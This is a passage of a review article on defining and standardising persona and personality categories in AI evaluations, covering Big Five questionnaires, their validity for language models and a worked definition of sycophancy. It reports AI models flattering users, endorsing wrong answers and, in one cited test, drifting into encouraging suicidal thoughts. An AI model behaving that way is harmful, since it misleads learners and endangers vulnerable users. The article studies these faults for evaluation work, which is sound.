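# Standardising persona and personality categories in AI evaluations

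## What persona and personality categories are and how evaluations use them

Persona and personality categories are labels such as "agreeable", "sycophantic", "vulnerable user" and "mentor". People who test AI systems use them to describe how a system behaves and to set up test situations. Most of these systems are language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, or the chatbots and assistants that companies build on them. The trait names and questionnaires come from personality psychology, and the characters come from storytelling. AI safety researchers added names for particular faults, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

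Researchers use the word "persona" frequently, but its meaning "stays vague", according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on giving a model its character from the start of training. The paper defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. In evaluations, the word usually means a described identity that a model or simulated user takes on for the length of a test.

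### One word, four uses

Suppose a school is testing a homework tutor that runs on a language model, and the school cares about agreeableness, roughly the tendency to be kind and accommodating. The word can come up at four points in the test.

The school's evaluator might give the tutor a personality questionnaire and calculate a score, such as 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness. Scores on several such traits make up a personality profile, which describes one model.

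The evaluator might instead assign the tutor a persona by writing in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that it is an agreeable, talkative economist. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) built personas from characteristics in four existing surveys, on happiness, occupation, personality and political stance. They then checked whether models kept to the assigned identity in survey answers, essays, social media posts and conversations.

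The agreeable party could also be the pupil, played by a second language model that follows a user persona. An agreeable pupil may accept a wrong answer that a stubborn one would dispute, so the choice of pupil affects which of the tutor's faults the evaluation reveals. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a method for writing such personas. A language model turns a list of demographic facts and personality traits, each trait set to low or high, into a self-description of 100 to 150 words that begins "I am" and shows the traits through behaviour.

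Finally, the evaluator might ask the tutor to play a mentor. Mentor is a character type, meaning a named role that many different personas fit. It is only associated with agreeableness, since most mentors are kind but some are not. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) drew up 275 such roles with help from a language model, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, then classified each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all.

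The 4.2 is a result of the test, while the economist, the pupil and the mentor are conditions that the evaluator sets before the tutor starts. A wrong profile gives the school a false description of its tutor. If the simulated pupil never behaved agreeably, the school's findings may still be accurate, but they come from a different test from the one intended. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by discarding responses that did not express the role well enough before analysing the rest.

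Psychologists also use language models to study people, which adds to the confusion. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models that assess people, models that play people, and models that are themselves measured. They argue that each setting needs its own evaluation standards. The settings are easy to confuse when they use the same questionnaire. For *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?* (2023), researchers gave GPT models statements such as "You regularly make new friends", but with "Men", "Barbers" or "Accountants" as the subject. The answers show how the models see barbers and accountants, not what personalities the models have.

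### Traits and types

A trait, such as agreeableness, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, which people have to a greater or lesser degree. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing to models, distinguishes traits from states, which are temporary. Shyness is a trait, while nervousness before an exam is a state. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) collects six characteristics of a trait from the psychological literature: it is internal to the person, lasts over time, shows across situations, distinguishes one person from another, influences behaviour and is a fair summary of that behaviour.

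The standard taxonomy of human traits, that is, the agreed list with definitions, is the Big Five. Psychologists derived it from the words people use to describe one another. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, explain the five through everyday adjectives, roughly as follows:

- Openness: curious, imaginative, original, with wide interests.
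- Conscientiousness: organised, reliable, thorough.
- Extraversion: energetic, assertive, talkative.
- Agreeableness: kind, generous, forgiving.
- Neuroticism: anxious, tense, given to worry. Some questionnaires score the opposite end and call it emotional stability.

A personality type is a category that a person either belongs to or doesn't. The best-known typology, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, uses four either-or choices (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving) to sort people into sixteen types with names such as INTJ. Unlike trait scores, types don't record how strongly a person leans each way. Someone who is slightly extraverted gets the same letter as someone who is extremely extraverted, but a different letter from a nearly identical person who falls just on the introverted side.

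AI evaluations blur the distinction between personality types and traits, because an evaluator who assigns a persona needs a description that fits in a sentence or two, and a score such as "agreeableness 3.7" doesn't provide one. Reusens and colleagues split each Big Five trait into two levels and use every combination, which gives 32 personas. The result is in effect a typology with twice as many types as Myers-Briggs.

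### How answers become scores

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, which psychologists call items. The version that Jiang and colleagues made for models presents one item at a time with five options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". "Love to help others" is a forward-keyed item for agreeableness, so "Very Accurate" scores five points and "Very Inaccurate" scores one. "Know the answers to many questions" is reverse-keyed for the same trait, because the human questionnaire it is based on counts modesty as part of agreeableness. "Very Accurate" therefore scores only one point, so a homework tutor that truthfully chooses it gets a lower agreeableness score. The trait score is the average over all the trait's items.

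Reverse-keyed items are included to detect response bias, a tendency to pick one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. A model that answers "Very Accurate" to both statements above gets five points and one point, which average to a neutral three. Jiang and colleagues therefore report the spread of the item scores as well as their mean. The older model BART averaged exactly 3.00 on openness with a standard deviation of 2.00, which on a five-point scale means that half its scores were ones and half were fives. People in the comparison data averaged 3.44 with a standard deviation of 1.06, so from its mean alone BART would have looked like a person slightly less open than average.

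All such answers are self-reports, in which the model answers questions about itself. Researchers often place the scores on a human scale to make them easier to interpret. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) expressed the scores of two early models as percentiles of a survey of about 1,015,000 people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more careful. It uses human data as a benchmark for the distribution of scores and does not suggest that a model and a person with equal scores are alike. That caution seems right, because a percentile shows how unusual the answers would be from a person, and the reader still has to find out what they mean when a model gives them.

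A score's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives consistent results when repeated or across its items. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct, which is what the test is meant to capture. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, make the textbook point that a test must be reliable to be highly valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

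Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. A test has content validity if its items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Experts judge this by reading the items, as *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) explains. A test has the right factor structure if factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items' scores rise and fall together, sorts the items into the groups its designers intended. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of another test of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they do not also correlate with scores on tests of unrelated constructs. A test predicts behaviour if its scores match what the model does in other tasks. Psychologists use the terms criterion validity and ecological validity for this.

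That last kind matters most to an evaluator, and the others do not guarantee it. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that a model can give reliable answers to an agreeableness questionnaire without behaving agreeably elsewhere. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models a questionnaire on sexism, had the same models write reference letters for men and women, and found that the questionnaire scores did not match the bias in the letters.

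### The default persona, and who needs the categories

A model shows a character even when nobody has assigned it one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this default persona by the two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it written by or about people. To predict this text well, it needs some model of character. For example, to continue a story about two rivals for a promotion, it has to keep track of what each of them wants. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust it until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

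Developers shape some of a model's character on purpose. Lambert, in a lecture course on training models with human feedback, quotes Anthropic on "character training", which the company introduced with its model Claude 3 to encourage traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. But Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes human-like behaviour as the default, which developers get without working for it. Lu and colleagues found that models keep to their default character during coding and other bounded tasks but drift away from it when users make emotional disclosures. A profile based on short, neutral questions may therefore describe the model's character only when it is most stable.

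Developers need the categories to know whether a round of training changed the trait they targeted. A buyer, such as the school, wants to compare products from different companies. Safety evaluators mostly use personas as test conditions. Lu and colleagues simulated a user in emotional distress, and over the conversation Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The benchmark consortium MLCommons has also written user personas into its safety tests. Social scientists give models demographic descriptions and survey them in place of people. Li and colleagues report that these virtual respondents are called "silicon samples".

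Researchers gave psychological tests to machines before language models existed. Ye and colleagues trace the practice to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. Personality questionnaires followed around 2022, when Jiang and colleagues published theirs and Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a 60-item questionnaire. Its scores were similar to those of human samples, and when asked about itself it gave an average age of 27.5 and answered "female" two times in three. In 2023, Serapio-García and colleagues added formal checks of reliability and validity, testing 18 models, in what became the Cambridge and Google DeepMind framework. Doubts have since grown. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes the profiles mostly to how they are measured. Contreras (2026), in *An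 LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire from behaviours specific to language models instead of human traits. Researchers still use human questionnaires, most recently in a study from November 2026.

### The problem of standardisation

Suppose the school now receives three reports on its tutor. The first gives a questionnaire score for agreeableness. The second gives a sycophancy rate from a benchmark, measuring how often the model gives in when simulated users push back against correct answers. The third gives a score for deference, one of the five factors in Contreras's questionnaire. The three terms sound related, so a busy reader might well average the scores.

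Agreeable, sycophantic and deferential tutors would respond differently to a pupil who shows them a weak essay and asks whether it is good. An agreeable tutor is kind but can still criticise the essay honestly. A sycophantic tutor praises it falsely. In ordinary English "deferential" is close in meaning to "sycophantic", but Contreras uses it to mean staying in scope and withholding judgment, so a deferential tutor might correct the spelling without saying whether the essay is good.

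There is little data on whether the scores nonetheless move together. Contreras gave 25 models a Big Five questionnaire alongside his own and found no significant correlation between the two sets of traits after correcting for the number of comparisons. With so few models, though, the test could miss a fairly strong link, and the largest correlation was .53. He had also written items on sycophantic agreement, but none of the five factors that emerged was a sycophancy factor. More worryingly for anyone who trusts labels, he tested each behaviour he set out to cover with both plain statements and short four-option scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −.07), even though he wrote both for the same intended category.

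Evaluations can also disagree about a trait they call by the same name. Zierahn and colleagues report that models tend to score low on neuroticism, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* similarly reports that models generally score above people on emotional stability. Two months later, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reported high neuroticism in almost all the models it covered. Two of them, Gemma 3 and GigaChat, scored highest on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire with its own neuroticism scale. The two studies used different models and different questionnaires, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. In St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García says there is no point in regulators setting up rules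 "if you don't know what you're measuring or enforcing".

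## Defining a category and checking it against existing ones

The school couldn't compare its three scores because, before testing began, nobody had written down what the school wanted to know. A definition sheet records this in about a page. It lists the decision the category will inform, what the category describes, which behaviours count and which don't, the situations in the test, and whether the result is a score or a type.

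### Filling in the sheet

The decision comes first because the other entries depend on it. If the school is choosing between two tutors, it needs a score that ranks them. If it is deciding whether one tutor may comment on essays without a teacher checking, it needs to know how often that tutor shows a particular fault. A ranking won't help with that decision, because the better of two tutors may still be too bad to use.

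"The tutor" can mean the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which many products may share), those weights running under a particular system prompt, or the finished product, including its prompt, filters and any recent changes. The choice affects the score considerably. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. They scored each reply 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.36 as a generic assistant but only 0.05 across 275 personas assigned by system prompt, while Gemma 3 1B's average rose from 0.37 to 0.59 with the personas. Each model's weights stayed the same, so these averages apply to the weights under particular system prompts rather than to the weights alone.

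It is easier to list behaviours that count as sycophancy than to classify the near misses. A tutor that calls a bad essay brilliant is flattering the pupil, but one that says "good start" and then corrects every paragraph is harder to classify. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that politeness and cooperative dialogue can resemble sycophancy while doing good in many settings. If a school's rating sheet doesn't settle such cases, its raters will settle them differently, and the school will find out only when it checks how well they agree.

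Evaluators need to choose the situations with the same care, because a score is an average over those included. A tutor may hold firm on arithmetic but give in on essays, which have no answer key.

The last entry is the choice between a scale and a type. Suppose the school runs 100 test conversations with each of two tutors, counts those in which the tutor flattered the pupil, and calls any tutor that scores above 50 "sycophantic". Tutor A scores 49 and tutor B scores 51. As with the Myers-Briggs letters, a small difference gives them opposite labels, while a tutor that scores 95 gets the same label as B. The labels could also change if the test were repeated. With 100 conversations, chance typically moves a score near 50 by about five points, so if B's true rate is 51%, a second test would put it at 50 or below nearly half the time. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based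 Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) suggests that a similar problem may explain some of the inaccuracy of type-based personality tests, since people tend to score near the middle.

Researchers lose information in the same way when they split their data into "high" and "low". Shah and colleagues also divided their personas at the median into a more agreeable and a less agreeable half. For one model, Yi 6B Chat, the full agreeableness scores had a correlation of −0.29 with sycophancy, which is very unlikely to be chance with 275 personas. Yet the two halves differed in sycophancy by just 0.02 standard deviations, which looks like no relation.

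A cut-off is reasonable when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to let a tutor into classrooms. The school should then choose the cut-off before seeing any results, based on how much flattery it can tolerate, and keep the scores next to the labels.

### Jingle and jangle

After drafting the sheet, the evaluator should check whether somebody has already measured the same thing, perhaps under another name. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two tests measure the same construct because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for assuming that they measure different constructs because their names differ. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness", since either could label the item "I finish whatever I begin". They also cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs in a single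 database of psychological tests, which creates many opportunities for both mistakes.

*Beyond redundancy* observes that psychologists worry mostly about jangle, partly because standard statistics are good at finding redundant tests. For AI evaluations, jingle is probably more harmful. Duplicate tests waste effort, but a buyer who compares two "sycophancy" scores that measure different things may choose the wrong product.

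Text similarity offers a quick check for both. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, applied one to a public collection of 4,452 personality items grouped into 459 scales. For every pair of scales, they compared the names and, separately, the items. Similar names with dissimilar items suggest a jingle fallacy, and the reverse suggests a jangle fallacy. They found 340 jingle and 164 jangle candidates. For example, two scales were both called "orderliness", but one had items about leaving a mess in one's room and the other had items about disliking routine. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale had seven items in common despite their different names.

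These counts depend on how similar two items must be to count as the same. Wulff and Mata derived their thresholds by assuming that the collection holds between 5 and 100 distinct constructs, a choice they call arbitrary but principled. They also tested how well text similarity predicts the relations between people's scores. For items the model had not seen in training, the predicted correlations between scales correlated at .63 with the observed ones. That comparison ignored the direction of the correlations, so a high similarity may link a trait to its opposite. Similar wording can also cover different things, such as self-reported stress and stress measured by the hormone cortisol, an example from Wulff and Mata's later paper.

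The slower check is to run both tests on the same models and look for convergent and discriminant validity. If two sycophancy tests rank thirty models in unrelated orders, their shared name is misleading. Different names may also be misleading, for example if a deference test and a sycophancy test rank the models in almost the same order.

But correlated scores can also mislead, because similar wording may be enough to produce them. *What are we really measuring?* argues that items can group together in a factor analysis because they share a vocabulary, whatever the psychology behind them. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* reports on a questionnaire built around the nonsense word "gavagai". People answered it very consistently, with a reliability of .91 out of a possible 1, and their scores correlated .41 with an established scale of beliefs about whether intelligence can grow. Respondents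 may have been able to tell from the surrounding words that the items were about whether something can change. An evaluator who finds a similar correlation between two AI questionnaires should therefore read the items before concluding anything about the models.

In *A Survey and Computational Atlas of Personality Models* (2026), Raetano, Gregor and Tamang mapped 44 models of human personality from seven research disciplines. They described every construct by a "factor chain", a set of adjectives, synonyms, verbs and nouns that defines it, and trained classifiers to recognise the constructs in text. The classifiers were 86.8% accurate on items that people had written for published questionnaires. When the researchers grouped the constructs by meaning, they found 15 clusters that cut across the seven disciplines, which fits the suspicion that psychologists have studied overlapping constructs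 under different names for decades.

The accuracy figure is evidence that the descriptions capture what the questionnaires' authors meant, although the classifiers misclassified roughly one item in eight. It can't show that two neighbouring constructs are the same. Raetano and colleagues warn that shared vocabulary is not enough to establish equivalence, and they offer the atlas as a tool for exploration. An evaluator can use it to find the likely neighbours of a new category, then read those neighbours' items and compare scores.

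### Turning a label into a test set

Many evaluators skip the sheet and have a language model write the test from the label. Perez and colleagues (2022) popularised this approach in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For a label such as "agreeableness", they had one model write statements that a person with the trait would or would not make. A second model rated how well each statement fitted, and the researchers kept the best. They then asked the model under test whether it would say each statement. The score was the share of answers that matched the trait. They produced 154 datasets with this and related methods, and human checkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

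That is an impressive result for the cost, but the checkers only confirmed that statements fitted a label, not whether they covered the whole category or excluded neighbouring categories. The definition came from whatever the writing model had learned about the word. The yes-or-no format is also a self-report, and Contreras's comparison of statements with scenarios is a reason not to rely on it alone.

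Newer test sets rely more on behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a prompt template to have a model write questions related to a concept, each with one answer that naturally exhibits the concept and one that exhibits its direct opposite. For gratitude, the template advises against questions like "Someone helped you. What do you say?" and suggests asking how the model would approach work emails. A test that contrasts gratitude with ingratitude may still not distinguish gratitude from ordinary politeness, so the evaluator has to add near misses. Such gaps are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses in construct validity.

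### A worked definition: sycophancy

For the homework tutor, a completed sheet might look like this.

| Entry | Sycophancy in the homework tutor |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the tutor may comment on essays and answers without a teacher checking |
| Thing described | The product pupils use, including its system prompt, on a stated date |
| Counts | Endorsing a wrong claim that the tutor rejects when asked neutrally; dropping a correct answer because the pupil objects; praising work well beyond the mark a teacher gave it |
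| Does not count | Confirming a right answer; a kind tone; deserved praise; changing an answer after a good argument; mistakes the tutor makes anyway |
| Situations | Right and wrong answers, strong and weak essays, pupils who push back and pupils who don't, calm and upset pupils |
| Form of result | Three separate rates, one for each behaviour that counts |
| Neighbours to measure separately | Warmth, agreeableness |

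The comparison with a neutral question follows Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If the user's claim is c, the model's answer is y and the correct answer is y\*, agreement is sycophantic when y = c but c ≠ y\*, and genuine when y = c = y\*. For example, if a pupil believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the tutor agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the tutor can do the sum. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not count ignorance as sycophancy.

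The sheet has a separate entry for each rate because a tutor can fail in one way and not in another. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (whether a model adopts the user's position) from praise (how highly it rates the position or the person). Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could increase either behaviour by adjusting a model's internal activity, with little effect on the other. So a company that trains its tutor to stop agreeing with wrong sums shouldn't expect it to stop overpraising weak essays.

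Other tests define "sycophancy" differently. If a pupil gives a correct answer and the tutor cheerfully confirms it, this doesn't count as sycophancy on the school's sheet. In the test by Shah and colleagues, where users state opinions and add a question like "Don't you agree?", any agreement counts, however sensible the opinion. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a conversation and rate the chatbot on eight items, grouped into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The cheerful tutor would gain points for supporting the pupil's viewpoint and more for enthusiasm. The scale makes more sense for the personal and moral conversations it is meant for, which have no answer key. But a school that compared its sycophancy rate with either score would commit the jingle fallacy.

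Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also deals with questions with no answer key. It describes sycophancy as excessive agreement with a person's perspective instead of challenging it. An automatic classifier, itself a Claude model, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. These criteria don't penalise an assistant for being kind as long as it is honest.

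The company applied the classifier to about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The overall rate depends on the mix of topics, and more than half of the sample was about health or careers, so it is a poor guide to how Claude would treat someone who asks only about a failing marriage. The rate was also 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't, which is why the school's sheet includes both kinds of pupil.

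Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may mislabel conversations, and its staff checked only a small subset by hand. The published rates combine all four criteria, so a reader can't tell whether Claude mostly sided with people against their partners or mostly overpraised their plans, and a developer might need different training for each.

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to sycophancy, but the two only partly overlap. Shah and colleagues had each model rate its personas on 40 items covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as .87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, the correlation was −.48, though its sycophancy scores hardly varied across personas. The link was looser in human ratings. In two samples of nearly 300 people each, Rehani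 and colleagues found correlations of .47 and .26 between how sycophantic and how agreeable a chatbot seemed, which means the two ratings shared 22% of their variation in one sample and 7% in the other. A school that used an agreeableness questionnaire to screen for sycophancy would therefore miss a lot of flattery and reject some AI tutors that are agreeable but not sycophantic.

### Warmth and sycophancy in one experiment

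None of these correlations shows whether making a model friendlier also makes it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They defined sycophancy as affirming a user's stated beliefs whether or not they are correct. A model could in principle have either quality without the other.

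The team took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used human ratings and an automatic measure. The automatic measure compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow words such as "The stranger said". To measure sycophancy, they asked factual questions with and without a wrong belief attached, for instance asking for the capital of France while suggesting that it is London.

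Warmer models made more mistakes even when the user expressed no belief. Across four sets of questions, the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. In a further analysis that took users' beliefs into account, the gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Only the extra four points or so are sycophancy as the paper defines it, since the rest is a general loss of accuracy. The gap reached 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

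To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, but the warm style included validating language, which is close to agreement, so the training may have taught some sycophancy directly, even though GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning and accuracy of every reply. When the team asked for warmth in the system prompt instead, the effects were similar but smaller and less consistent, so a result for a retrained model doesn't carry over to a product made friendly by a prompt.

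The experiment could find a link between warmth and sycophancy only because the two had separate definitions and measures. On a scale that counts enthusiasm as part of sycophancy, such as the one by Rehani and colleagues, a model trained to sound more enthusiastic would score higher even if it never endorsed a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers might break the link by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Testing whether that works would also require scoring warmth and sycophancy separately.

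## Deciding whether human personality categories fit a language model

The school's sheet defines sycophancy through behaviours that a rater can count in a transcript. It lists agreeableness only as a related trait to measure separately, and an evaluator will probably use a Big Five questionnaire to do so. Psychologists have spent decades refining these questionnaires on people. Researchers disagree about whether the categories also apply to language models, partly because they have been comparing different things.

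### The case for human questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best case for borrowing human categories in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Psychologists check a questionnaire by looking at how scores vary together across many respondents, so one set of answers from a model isn't enough. The team therefore simulated 1,250 respondents with each of 18 models. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, containing details such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer options.

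Each simulated respondent answered two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression, values and creativity. The researchers put every item in a separate prompt, so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. They recorded the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

To check convergent and discriminant validity, the researchers compared correlations between matching traits on the two inventories, such as extraversion with extraversion, with correlations between non-matching traits. They required an average gap of at least .40. For GPT-4o, matching traits correlated at .90 and the gap was .48, so non-matching traits correlated at about .42 on average, ignoring signs.

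| Model | Average correlation between matching traits | Gap to non-matching traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 |
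| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Six base models | −.01 to .05 | −.24 to .01 |

Five models reached .40, and two more missed it by .02 or less. None of the base models, which have had only pre-training, reached .40. The other twelve are instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, and among these the larger models generally did better.

Reliability followed a similar pattern. The researchers measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely a scale's items agree and has a maximum of 1. For the base model PaLM 62B, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. A negative alpha means that responses to items meant to measure the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. The instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high .90s.

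The 11 extra tests were used to check criterion validity, here meaning whether a trait relates to other things as it does in people. Conscientious people tend to value achievement and conformity, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with those values at .74 and .73. The five models that reached the .40 gap also had acceptable or better results for reliability and on these tests. The published claim that the measurements are reliable and valid is suitably limited to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

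The team then tried to set the traits by prompting. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and added qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by 3.67 points, out of a possible 4 on a five-point scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's shifted by only 0.78.

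Setting all five traits at once was harder. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average, but the small Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose only from 2.88 when it was told to be extremely low in the trait to 3.52 when it was told to be extremely high.

Serapio-García and colleagues recognise that all of this could show only that models fill in questionnaires consistently. They therefore had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts under the same trait prompts, and ran the posts through software that estimates personality from text. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

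That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the same prompt produced both the answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious chooses the anxious answers and then writes anxious posts. This is good evidence that the model applies a description consistently across two tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves without a personality description.

### The case against, from 244 models

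In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) studied how models differ from one another. They first assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories, and found it insufficient for the original human items but sufficient for items adapted for language models. For example, the well-known human item "I leave my belongings around" doesn't suit a language model, because a model has no belongings.

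The team gave the best of the inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If scores had an overall standard deviation of one point, the models' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points.

Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. Two scores that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so a profile that lists all five traits contains far less information than it appears to. Rewriting the items made them sensible to ask a model, but the answers didn't have the structure that the Big Five has in people.

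Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and found signs that tuning shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that the tuned models were the ones that gave coherent answers. Together, these results suggest that the training that makes a model's answers consistent enough to score also makes its profile more like those of competing models. A typical assistant describes itself as kind, organised and calm because its developers trained it to behave that way, and most developers want roughly the same assistant.

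### Differences within a model and between models

Suppose the school tests two tutors, each with two system prompts, one describing a kind teacher and the other a harsh one. Tutor A scores 4.6 and 1.8 for agreeableness, and tutor B scores 4.5 and 2.1. The prompt moves the score by more than two points, but the tutors' averages, 3.2 and 3.3, are almost the same. The school therefore has a good check on whether the prompt worked, but almost no help in choosing a tutor.

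Both studies can be right because Serapio-García and colleagues calculated their correlations within each model, across self-descriptions and question wordings, while Zierahn and colleagues calculated how much of the variance lies between models. Questionnaire scores can track every change of persona within one model without distinguishing that model from others.

Some studies do report differences between models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) tested six models and found significant differences on four of the five traits. But a significant difference is only one that is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes significant. If 3% of the variance lies between models and the rest is run-to-run noise, the reliability of an average over n runs is 0.03n / (1 + 0.03(n − 1)). That is .03 for one run, .24 for ten and .76 for a hundred. With a hundred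 runs, a researcher could therefore rank the models fairly reliably on a difference too small for any pupil to notice.

The size of the gap also depends on the trait. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports averages over 20 runs for three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 scored 4.24 on agreeableness, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 4.27. People averaged 3.66 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the models were much closer to each other than two randomly chosen people would usually be. On extraversion, though, GPT-3.5 scored 3.78 and GPT-4o scored 3.15, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. A human inventory can therefore separate some pairs of models on some traits. The gap may not reflect the trait itself, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* attributes most differences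 between models to response bias.

The evidence within a model also has limits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that answers didn't separate into the five human factors even across many prompted personas. In the Cambridge and Google DeepMind study, GPT-4o's average correlation of .42 between non-matching traits was also high, given that the Big Five are only weakly related in people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) argues for a stricter test than whether scores follow the intended traits, in which a population of simulated respondents should reproduce the factor structure found in people and the result should carry over from one questionnaire to another. Anyone who wants to replace human survey respondents with a model needs that stricter test, but a developer who only wants to know whether a prompt made the tutor sound kinder can use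 a weaker one.

### When the factors don't appear

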